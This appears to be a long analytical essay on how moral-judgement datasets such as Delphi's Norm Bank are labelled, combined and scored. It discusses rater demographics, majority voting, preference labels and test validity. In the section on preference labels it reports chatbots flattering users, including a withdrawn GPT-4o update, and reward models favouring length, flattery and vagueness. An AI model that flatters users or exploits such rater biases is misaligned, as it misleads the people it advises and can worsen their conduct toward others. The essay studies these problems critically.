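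A rater who sees one of these questions will settle on a reading without noticing, and the label doesn't record which one she chose. Disagreement will then look like a difference in values when raters have settled on different readings, and agreement will look like a moral consensus even if they were all thinking of their health.

### Is there a line between morals and manners?

Jiang and colleagues could reply with the view they adopted in 2025, that no coherent line divides moral norms from social conventions. If that view is right, nobody could do the sorting that Talat and colleagues ask for.

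The psychologist Elliot Turiel is the main defender of the distinction. On his account, people see moral offences as more serious than conventional ones, wrong in other places too, and wrong whatever an authority says. In the usual demonstration, researchers ask children whether an act would be all right at a school where the teacher allowed it. Children tend to say that wearing pyjamas to class would be all right, but that hitting another child would not.

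Critics object that the three signs don't reliably occur together. A 2007 study by Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and others, which Jiang and colleagues cite, asked adults about harms less typical of the playground, such as a ship's captain having a sailor whipped. Many participants thought the whipping more acceptable if it happened centuries ago or if the captain's superiors permitted it. Later work in seven societies, led by Daniel Fessler, found that people judged harmful acts less severely when the acts were remote in time or place or had an authority's approval. Other psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, see moral judgement as one use of a more general capacity to evaluate conduct.

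This criticism shows that Turiel's three signs don't define a sharp boundary, but it is a weaker defence of Delphi. The dispute is about whether rudeness and cruelty break norms of the same kind, and drinking soy milk with an allergy or mowing bare earth doesn't break a social norm at all. Someone could accept the critics' whole case and still want medical advice kept out of a moral dataset.

The reply also creates a problem for its defenders, because if there is no separate class of moral norms, a "bad" from Delphi means something like "people here would disapprove", and calling it a moral judgement overstates it. A fuzzy boundary between morality and etiquette also leaves plenty of clear cases on either side. Someone who asks whether they may leave a dying parent in a care home is asking a moral question, wherever psychologists draw the line.

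Delphi's written verdicts preserve part of the difference. They describe throwing a metal ball as "dangerous" and throwing a meatball as "rude". The three classes remove this difference by grouping danger, rudeness and wickedness together as negative. Jiang and colleagues use accuracy on those classes as one of their main measures of success.

### How people and models sort the norms

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, provide evidence about both people and machines. They tested whether the parts of a language model that produce moral answers respond to moral content, to norms of any kind, or just to the word "morally" in the question. For this they wrote pairs of short phrases in which one phrase is better by a particular standard. One moral pair contrasts "Comforting a crying child at the playground" with "Mocking a crying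 child at the playground". An etiquette pair contrasts greeting the host at a party with avoiding the host, and a prudence pair contrasts inspecting the tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. Other pairs concerned taste or the use of evidence, and some described things or situations without judging anyone's conduct.

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. They said which version was better and whether anyone's conduct was in question, and rated from 0 to 3 how much each standard accounted for the difference. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four annotators agreed with its intended direction and type, and its moral rating met a set limit.

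227 pairs passed. The moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, and the 107 pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. For 61 of those 107, every annotator gave a moral rating of zero. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.977 on which version was better and 0.738 on the type of standard. Both are well above the 0.51 that SBIC's workers reached on offensiveness.

So people can tell a moral fault from a practical or social one, at least when the example is clear. But the researchers wrote the pairs to be clear. In most of the 15 that failed, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one, which fits the view that some cases are easy and others fall between standards. Everyday rules of thumb probably fall between standards more often than these pairs do, since nobody designed them to keep the standards apart.

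Liga and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they had already picked out the ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that seemed most important for moral answers. They then ran the model on the worse version of a pair, copied in one head's output from the better version, and measured how much the answer changed. From this they calculated each head's share of the total effect.

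The ten heads' share was no larger for moral pairs than for etiquette or prudence, which suggests that the heads aren't specifically moral. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". The same heads also mattered for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person, and when the prompt omitted "morally", their share for these phrases was as large as for the norms. These phrases are close to the soy milk case, where "bad" means bad for somebody.

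When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was a matter of, the models' answers matched the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. The models seem to distinguish between norms but reach verdicts in largely the same way whichever norm applies. Removing the information about the standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

The wording of prompts can also mislead researchers. Liga and colleagues looked at 91 patterns of activity in one small model that had appeared to separate moral from neutral phrases. These patterns mostly responded to the word "morally". Their average strength on moral phrases fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word changed from "morally" to "typically". On neutral phrases, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" was added.

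These results don't settle the argument between Turiel and his critics, because a language model can group norms together for reasons unrelated to human minds. The models were also fairly small, and Delphi wasn't among them. Still, a model trained on a single "bad" label for theft, bad manners and allergies is unlikely to distinguish them in its verdicts. In clear cases, people can name the standard they are applying if asked one more question, and a dataset that recorded their answers would let its users decide whether to count manners as moral.

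### Choosing the better of two replies

Chatbot developers use an even broader label, for which a rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on many such choices to score replies, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. People often say the resulting chatbot follows human values, which treats the raters' choices as evidence of those values.

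The usual model assumes that the probability of choosing reply A over reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference between them appears. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so the choices can't fix the point at which a reply becomes acceptable. This is the difficulty with the Scruples pairs again. If someone asks how to hide a debt from her husband and both replies help her do it, the rater can only say which helps better.

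Scruples at least told its workers to compare the acts ethically. Raters asked which reply is "better" can weigh accuracy, clarity, tone, length and moral sense together, and a single choice doesn't show which of them decided it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters score a reply 0.5 higher for being the more honest one and 0.8 higher for being a hundred words longer. A less honest reply that is a hundred words longer then scores 0.3 higher overall, and raters choose it about 57% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices gives the less honest reply a higher score because raters like thorough answers, even if none of them prefers dishonesty.

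*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict people's preferences on pairs of replies in which one version exaggerated a single feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's in about 40%. These results suggest that the problem lies partly in the models, which can turn a slight leaning in raters' choices into a strong one.

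Agreement with the user is the most worrying of these features for moral questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users who give a thumbs-up are answering an even vaguer question than "which is better?", and they may well give one because the reply pleased them.

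Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how sycophancy affects advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more.

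The participants in these experiments preferred the replies that made them behave worse towards other people, so their ratings are poor evidence of what they value on reflection. Users who rate a chatbot's advice about their own quarrels are judging disputes they are part of, whereas on "Am I the Asshole" strangers decide who was at fault. Preference labels are still useful for much of what they were meant to do, such as making replies clearer and more helpful, and developers can give raters written standards to apply.

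## Who the raters were and how their answers were combined

Even when raters answer a moral question directly, each label records only one person's view. Inferring what most of a named population thinks from these labels (moving from claim 2 to claim 3) requires knowing who the raters were and how the developers combined their answers.

### The people behind the Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe the raters as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The team had no direct access to the workers who labelled the source datasets, so it reprints what the original papers report.

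| Source | Share of Norm Bank | White | Black | Women | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 86.7% | 89% | 7% | 55% | 137 workers; 44% had a bachelor's degree |
| Moral Stories | 8.6% | 76.9% | 6.2% | 49.2% | 98.5% in the US; 53.1% had a bachelor's or graduate degree |
| SBIC | 1.7% | 82% | 4% | 55% | Average age 36 |
| Scruples | 1.7% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | |
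| ETHICS | 1.3% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | |

Nearly 87% of the Norm Bank therefore goes back to 137 people. That is more than 10,000 items per worker, since the conversion made about five items from each rule of thumb. How well the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements reflect public opinion depends on how many people answered and how the researchers chose them. Even a random sample of 137 adults who all answered the same question would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Social Chemistry's workers weren't a random sample, and each rule came from only one of them.

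None of these figures covers politics or religion. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, by Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır, cites research showing that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, lists SBIC among the datasets whose makers chose workers for their liberal views. Sap led both that study and the SBIC project.

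The developers originally called their moral judgements diverse. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early version of the critique by Talat and colleagues, points out that "diverse" could describe the opinions, the raters' backgrounds or the range of examples, and objects that the developers gave no evidence of varied backgrounds. The figures in the later versions show a fair mix of ages and genders but little variety in race or country. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example of the consequences, which is that Delphi outputs "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean.

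### How much the choice of raters matters

A narrow pool of raters would do little harm if other people would have given the same answers. Jiang and colleagues cite work in experimental philosophy which found that people's intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, although other philosophers dispute this. Such stability is plausible for judgements about acts such as stealing from a friend, but there is good evidence that judgements of offensive language vary between groups.

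Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. Participants rated how offensive and how racist they found each post, then answered questions about their attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs, for example, measured resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. The table gives correlations between these attitudes and the offensiveness ratings. A positive number means that people who scored higher on that attitude scale tended to find the posts more offensive.

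| Trait | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Conservative raters were more lenient about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. Making every label a little stricter or more lenient would therefore not correct for a mostly liberal pool, because the right correction depends on the post.

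Attitudes also mattered much more than race. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. By a rough calculation, race accounts for about 1% of the variation in these ratings and racist beliefs for about 26%. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. A team that recruited more Black raters but ignored attitudes could still have a badly skewed pool.

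A further study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, was closer to ordinary dataset annotation. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. The links between raters' attitudes and their ratings were weaker but mostly ran in the same directions, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

These differences may carry over into models. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the participants' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxic text. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people with high levels of racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people with low levels (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their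 work a pilot.

Their participants did not say whether it was wrong to post anything, and attitudes to free speech might well affect that answer even more.

### Delphi's answers to morality questionnaires

If raters' values shape labels, a model trained on those labels might show a recognisable moral outlook. Fraser and colleagues looked for one by giving Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. Delphi outputs only three classes, so they rewrote each item as several prompts, such as "An action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition". They scored how often the outputs fitted the value the item was meant to measure.

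In Delphi's answers to one questionnaire, personal autonomy scored higher than religious purity or duties to the community. In its answers to another, care and fairness scored higher than authority, purity and loyalty. The third questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Delphi's answers agreed with every item about giving everyone's welfare equal weight, and with none about harming some people for the greater good. In surveys of people, liberals typically value care and fairness above the rest, and younger and better educated respondents tend to do the same. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers resemble those of the kind of people who supplied most of its labels.

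That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The raters never took the questionnaires, and Delphi started from a language model already trained on a great deal of web text. Its outputs were also unstable. Prompts about religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10, while prompts about following scripture, which measure the same value, scored 10. Some outputs contradicted the profile. People who care mostly about autonomy tend not to condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi classed all five such stories as wrong. A much better test would be to give the same questionnaires to the starting model, or to versions of Delphi trained on raters with different politics.

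Delphi also classed 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. When psychologists showed these scenes to 330 people, the average wrongness rating was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi's output on these items is inaccurate even as a report of what people think.

On divisive questions, a single verdict leaves out many people's views. Given "Aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" and a later one "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most. (The poll asked about the law, so it is only a rough guide to moral opinion.) They suggest that minority views disappeared when researchers averaged several annotations into one label. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the rules in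 Social Chemistry came from individual workers and were never put to a vote. But training can also remove minority views. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model trained on every separate answer still makes the fewest errors by matching the largest group.

### Newer and wider samples

Recent projects recruit more widely, but a varied pool is not necessarily representative. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses two existing pools that differ in this way. One has 1,082 volunteers from an opt-in research site, of whom about 28% were white and 32% were men. The other has 262 people recruited by quota to resemble the US population, of whom 75% were white and 47% were men. The volunteer pool is larger and more varied, but the quota sample is better evidence of what most Americans think, even though about two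 thirds of its members were college educated.

Other projects look for people with relevant experience. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collected toxicity ratings from Americans on posts about eight groups often targeted by online abuse. It chose groups that were well represented among the available raters. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across languages and cultures, used raters in several Asian countries, including 15 in Singapore. Its Hindi-speaking raters were all Hindu, while its English-speaking Indian raters were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. So few raters can catch mistakes that Americans would miss, like Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand, but they can't show what most Indians think.

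Newer datasets also contain more information about their raters. Of the four that *Who and What?* (2026) analyses, two include raters' politics, one their attitudes to hate speech, and one their country and moral values. This information is useful because race predicted ratings only weakly. But the raters in all four judged toxicity, hate speech or offence, not wrongness.

### What a majority vote does to disagreement

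Suppose a population has two groups. Members of the larger group, 70% of the population, each find a certain post acceptable with probability 0.8. Members of the smaller group find it acceptable with probability 0.2. The chance that a randomly chosen rater accepts the post is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

If three raters each independently answer "acceptable" with probability 0.62, the probability that at least two do, making "acceptable" the majority label, is 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 + 0.62³ ≈ 0.68. The majority label becomes more predictable as the number of raters grows.

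| Raters | Chance that the label is "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 101 | 99% |

Each added rater makes the label a better record of what most people think, because most people do accept the post. But the label doesn't show that 38% of people object, or that the smaller group makes 63% of the objections. If hundreds of people rated each of 1,000 posts like this one, nearly all of the labels would be "acceptable". A typical member of the larger group would disagree with about 200 of them, and a typical member of the smaller group with about 800.

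Small panels can also leave out a group entirely. With three raters, the chance that all three belong to the larger group is 34%. If every worker labels equally often, a panel of three has about an 88% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 4% of the pool, as Black workers did in SBIC.

Adding more raters doesn't correct for skewed recruitment. Suppose the smaller group in the population makes up 55% of a platform's workers. A random worker then accepts the post with probability 0.47, so a large enough panel will almost always label it "unacceptable", even though 62% of the population accepts it.

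### The ox and the jury

Talat and colleagues argue that a well-known argument for pooling answers doesn't carry over to ethics. They recount a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the real weight. But an ox has one weight, which anyone can check, and they call it a category error to treat morality as the same sort of thing.

Averaging people's guesses of an ox's weight works well because some guess too high and others too low, for unrelated reasons, so their errors mostly cancel. If a thick coat makes the ox look heavier to everyone, the average will be too high, however many people guess.

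The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result for votes in 1785, now called the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person votes for the answer they believe and is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

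where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If *p* is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, P approaches 0. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time when *p* is 0.6, and about 2% of the time when *p* is 0.4.

Moral questions may not meet the theorem's first condition, that there is a correct answer for the voters to find. Talat and colleagues describe ethics as something that people continually form and revise through debate. If ethics is only that, a vote of 62 to 38 measures the voters' opinions, and the theorem doesn't apply.

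A moral realist, who thinks that some moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes, can resist this conclusion. The theorem requires a correct answer to exist, but nobody has to be able to look it up, so the contrast with the ox, whose weight could be checked, proves less than it seems to. A realist might add that people are probably better than chance at judging familiar conduct, such as keeping a lost wallet, when they know the facts and have nothing to gain. A realist could also cite the similarities between moral systems that Jiang and colleagues draw from law, anthropology and psychology, although a shared bias would also produce agreement.

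It is hard to know whether *p* is above one half when the answer can't be checked. Talat and colleagues say that most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people. A realist who rejects that prejudice has to accept that *p* is below one half on such questions there, so adding raters makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

Raters from one country and one platform are also not independent, because they share much of their upbringing and many of their blind spots. Suppose each rater is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of questions, but with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, where their culture misleads them. On average they are right 62% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority of 101 such raters would be right 99% of the time. With shared blind spots, the majority would be right on nearly all of the first kind of question and wrong on nearly all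 of the second, so its accuracy could never rise much above 80%.

Even for a realist, then, the theorem gives a reason to trust a broad international pool about everyday theft or cruelty, but not 137 American crowdworkers about abortion. The theorem fits the original ratings of offence somewhat better, because whether a post would offend at least one person is a matter of fact. Converting those ratings into moral labels removes this advantage.

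### Models that keep the disagreement

A model can predict how raters' answers would divide instead of predicting one label, for example that 62% of raters would accept a post. Users can then see that people disagree but, as Gordon and colleagues point out, not who disagrees or why. A prediction of 62% fits the two groups in the invented example, but it also fits a population in which everyone is unsure and leans slightly towards accepting the post.

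A model with a separate output for each rater can distinguish these cases, because it would predict about 0.8 for some raters and about 0.2 for others. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which modelling individual raters improved both estimates of uncertainty and predictions of the majority's answer. Such models need many labels from each rater. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which predicts ratings from raters' backgrounds, excludes raters who gave fewer than 20 labels.

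In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced, a developer first decides the make-up of an imaginary jury, such as six men and six women divided equally between four racial groups. The system picks matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new comment and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to measure how much the result depends on which individuals it picked. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

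To test the method, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for detecting toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every rater. It also predicted the combined ratings better, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.41, so keeping the disagreement between raters did not reduce accuracy.

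The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black people a central place on juries about toxicity, because they are common targets of harassment. Others might want a jury that matches the national population, or one drawn from the forum where the comment appeared. In the invented example, the post's expected acceptance would be 62% if seven of the ten jurors came from the larger group, and 38% if seven came from the smaller group. The software can use either jury, but the developer has to justify the choice.

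A jury also can't include people who aren't in the dataset. About ten of Social Chemistry's 137 workers were Black, so a system trained on its labels would have to base every Black juror on that small group. Even an accurate record of disagreement doesn't settle what to do about it. Fraser and colleagues ask whether knowing that 70% of annotators think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong determines how a machine should act.

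Another approach is to let raters discuss examples before their answers are combined. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues hired a small group of Americans to label online comments for qualities such as respect and moral outrage. The raters helped refine the definitions during training and met every week to discuss difficult examples. This is closer to the debate that Talat and colleagues consider essential to ethics. *Annotator in the Loop* reports higher agreement than with traditional methods. Discussion can make each rater more likely to be right by bringing up facts and interpretations they had missed, but it also makes their answers less independent, so the others may repeat a persuasive rater's mistake.

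## What a high test score does and does not show

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi makes the correct judgement 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen in training. A test can reveal a flaw in the training labels only if its answer key doesn't have the same flaw, so this high score doesn't rule out serious damage from flawed labels.

### The test items went through the same conversion

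The test portion of the Norm Bank also contains converted SBIC posts. If "bad" is the wrong label for friendly swearing, Delphi learns the error in training, and repeating it in the test counts as a correct answer.

Suppose that Delphi's outputs match the converted labels on a share A of posts, and that the converted labels match the raters' own moral answers on a share C. If there are only two possible answers, the share of posts on which Delphi matches the raters' own answers lies between

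A + C − 1 and 1 − |A − C|.

In the invented example of 1,000 posts, 85% of the converted labels matched the raters' own answers (C). If Delphi matched 93% of the converted labels (A), it would match somewhere between 78% and 92% of the raters' own answers. The test can't narrow that range, because it measures only A. Even a model that raised A to 100% would match exactly 85% of the raters' answers. A model that answered every question as the raters would have would also score 85% on this test, lower than a model that had learned the conversion's mistakes.

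SBIC supplies 2,960 of the 98,740 test items in Delphi's free-form mode, where the input describes an action. Even if all of those labels were wrong, correcting them could change free-form accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Delphi matched 92.7% of the free-form test labels on a two-class scale, so the corrected figure would be between 89.7% and 95.7%.

The SBIC conversion therefore can't have inflated the overall score by much. But the score is almost no evidence that the conversion was sound, since Delphi could have missed every SBIC item and still scored 97%. Anyone who wants to use Delphi to judge posts needs to know how often its verdicts on posts match the moral judgements people give when asked directly.

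The shared answer key affects many more items in the yes/no mode, where Delphi accepts or rejects a moral statement. About half of the 39,440 test statements seem to be rules of thumb with the judgement reversed, as in the training data. Delphi matched 98.1% of the test labels. It may have got some of them right by spotting reversals, because a statement such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" is odd enough to stand out. The answer key can also contain the same conflicts between opposing rules as the training data.

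### Where the 92.8% comes from

The 92.8% appears to be an average of two human ratings, not a count of matches with the labels. For each mode, Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 items, had three Mechanical Turk workers judge whether Delphi's written verdict was plausible, and took the majority answer. They also compared Delphi's outputs with the labels automatically. The table gives both kinds of result for Delphi and GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The figures are percentages for the validation portion, which the developers also kept out of training.

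| Model | Mode | Class matches the label (two classes) | Wording points the same way as the label | Raters find the verdict plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Free-form | 93.5 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Delphi | Yes/no | 98.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | Free-form | 68.9 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | Yes/no | 82.2 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3, no examples | Free-form | 52.3 | – | – |
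| GPT-3, no examples | Yes/no | 68.1 | – | – |

Delphi's two plausibility ratings average (91.2 + 94.3) / 2 = 92.75. Jiang and colleagues compare this with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples, which is the average of two label-matching scores, (52.3 + 68.1) / 2. In this case, comparing different measures understates Delphi's lead, because its own label-matching scores average about 95.8%.

The 60.2% is also a weak baseline because of how the researchers obtained it. They attached a description of each class to the action and picked the class that made the whole text most predictable to GPT-3. This method scored 52.3% in free-form mode, below the 66.1% that always choosing the most common class would have scored. The low score probably has more to do with the method than with what GPT-3 had learned about right and wrong. GPT-3 with 30 examples is a fairer comparison, and its headline figure of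 82.8% averages the same two ratings as Delphi's.

In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues describe the 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels. Plausibility is an easier standard to meet than matching a label, since "it's rude" and "it's understandable" are both plausible verdicts on leaving a party early. But the raters were apparently judging the verdict itself, so this part of the evaluation doesn't depend on the converted labels. However, a random sample of 1,000 free-form items would include only about 30 SBIC posts, and the results table doesn't separate them from the rest.

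The ratings are also weak evidence about the quality of the labels. In free-form mode, Delphi's verdicts had the same moral direction as the labels 94.6% of the time, but raters accepted only 91.2% of them. If the rated sample was typical, at least 3.4% of the verdicts (3.8% in yes/no mode) agreed with the label and still struck most raters as implausible. Some of these will have had the right direction but the wrong phrase, such as "it's dangerous" for something merely rude. Others may have accurately reproduced bad labels. Researchers could check by asking the same raters to judge the Norm Bank's own verdicts. If raters accepted only 93% of those, Delphi would gain little from learning them more accurately.

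### Counting two classes instead of three

Delphi's accuracy is 80.4% when all three of its classes are counted separately, compared with a baseline of 40.6% for always choosing the most common class. Jiang and colleagues also merged "good" with "discretionary" because the border between them is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, could count as good or as a matter of choice, but it plainly isn't bad. Merging the two classes raised Delphi's accuracy to 93.5% and the baseline to 66.1%.

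Merging the "good" and "discretionary" classes removed 13.1 of Delphi's 19.6 percentage points of error, or about two thirds of its mistakes. The baselines imply that 66.1% of the items had one of these two labels. Delphi therefore gave about one in five of those items (13.1 / 66.1) the other label.

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which acts Delphi classes as bad. But telling people they may do something is different from telling them it is good to do. A model that classed every permissible act as good could get 100% on the two-class test, even though it would class eating crisps as good along with visiting a sick friend.

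### What GPT-4's 79.5% means

The 2025 version adds results for two later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (79.4%) and GPT-4 (79.5%), both tested without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't enable language models to fully predict people's moral judgements. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, and developers have released several generations of models since, so these scores don't show what current systems can do. But anyone who gives a newer model this test will have the same problem interpreting its score.

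GPT-4 may have predicted people's moral judgements less well than Delphi did. Its answers may also have differed from the labels where the labels were wrong or where people disagree. Or it may have had too little information about the Norm Bank's conventions, such as whether "bad" covers foolish and unhealthy acts as well as immoral ones. Delphi had well over a million training examples to learn those conventions from.

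GPT-3's results suggest that labels and conventions explain part of such a gap. Its accuracy in yes/no mode rose from 68.1% with no examples to 82.2% with 30. Thirty examples can show a model what sort of answer the developers expect, but they are too few to teach it much about morality.

GPT-3 also came closer to Delphi when people rated its verdicts than when the verdicts were compared with the labels. In free-form mode with 30 examples, GPT-3's verdicts matched the direction of the label 15.8 percentage points less often than Delphi's, but raters found them plausible only 7.3 points less often. The automatic comparison used a list of about 1,000 phrases from the Norm Bank, so it may have misclassified GPT-3's less familiar wording. In yes/no mode, the gap shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.7, so GPT-3 probably predicted people's judgements less well than Delphi.

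A model that scores near 80% can still give verdicts that people respect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment in which 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations as more morally correct than those of other participants. However, fluent writing may have raised GPT-3.5's ratings, and defending a judgement is a different task from predicting one.

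To find out what GPT-4's score means, researchers could take 1,000 test items and pick out the 205 or so on which GPT-4 and the label disagree. New raters would see both verdicts in random order, without knowing where either came from, and say which fits their own view of the act, that both do, or that they need more information. If they mostly chose the label, that would show that GPT-4 really is worse at predicting what people think. If they split evenly, GPT-4's agreement with people would be closer to 90%. The researchers should do the same for Delphi's disagreements with the labels, and include some items on which the models and the label agree, in case all of them are wrong. Sorting the results by the source of the items would show whether the problems are mostly in SBIC posts and reversed rules.

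### Tests with other answer keys

Several of Delphi's other tests use answers that didn't come from the Norm Bank, so they can provide evidence that held-out accuracy can't.

Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by starting with simple acts and adding or changing the context. For example, Delphi and GPT-3 both gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's verdict changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. Delphi's accuracy was 88.7%, against 75.4% for GPT-3 with three examples and 72.6% with 30. The developers report a lead of 16.1 points, measured against the weaker GPT-3 result. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues add that when context changed people's judgements, Delphi's outputs always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases they also matched the size of the change.

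This is evidence of convergent validity, since it compares Delphi with people's judgements of the acts themselves. But the developers chose the situations, and a set of 259 is too small to reveal rare failures. Delphi classed genocide as "okay" if it creates jobs, and torturing a cat as "okay" if others don't see it. It also classed practising the drums as "okay" at 12:15 pm but "rude" at 12:30 pm. A few answers like these barely lower an average score, but they are reason enough not to trust a moral adviser that gives them.

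A harder test used questions that people had asked Delphi's public demo and that Delphi tended to get wrong. Five annotators made new judgements of each situation. A version of Delphi with added moral rules was 3.7 points more accurate than the original on these questions, but 2.0 points less accurate on a sample of the Norm Bank. A developer who looked only at Norm Bank accuracy would have kept the original, even though it was less accurate on the new judgements.

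Jiang and colleagues also retrained Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five parts of ETHICS, which include justice, duty and virtue as well as everyday morality. Delphi beat both models it was built from on all five parts. Its biggest gain was on duty, where it scored 49.6%, compared with 24.7% for the better of the other two. This too supports convergent validity, because the questions in ETHICS are directly about morality, though the everyday part overlaps with Delphi's training data.

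The hate speech results are closer to evidence of predictive validity. After training on 100 tweets from Latent Hatred, a benchmark drawn from hate groups and their followers, Delphi was 71.0% accurate, compared with 67.1% for T5-11B and 66.5% for Unicorn. When the 100 examples came from a different benchmark, Delphi's lead over Unicorn on Latent Hatred was under one point and not statistically significant. On both hate speech benchmarks, though, success may only show that SBIC is useful for measuring offence. Retraining also replaced Delphi's moral verdicts with "hate" and "not hate", so the test didn't evaluate those verdicts.

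The conversion most needs a test of discriminant validity. Researchers would collect posts that are offensive or wrong but not both, such as reclaimed slurs and polite lies, and check whether Delphi's verdicts track offensiveness or wrongness. Jiang and colleagues report no such test.

### The human rights probe

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with Delphi+ on 8,094 human rights statements, which they wrote by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people. They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any departure from that as bias. Delphi erred on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. Its error rate was 6.1% for descriptions of people's economic and social position, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

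When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 statements. They suggest that the original wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, rather than how it ought to be. If they are right, the first version of the probe mixed a factual question with a moral one, and most of the 105 errors were not moral judgements against anyone. Someone who answers "no" to the original statement might be correctly reporting that some country denies poor people this right.

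A model could also score well simply by learning to accept the phrase "people should have the right to" whatever follows it, because people usually agree with such sentences. Some of the researchers' statements call for disagreement, such as one about a group being held in slavery, and these partly guard against that. A stronger check would add rights that nobody has, such as "wealthy people should have the right to ignore court orders".

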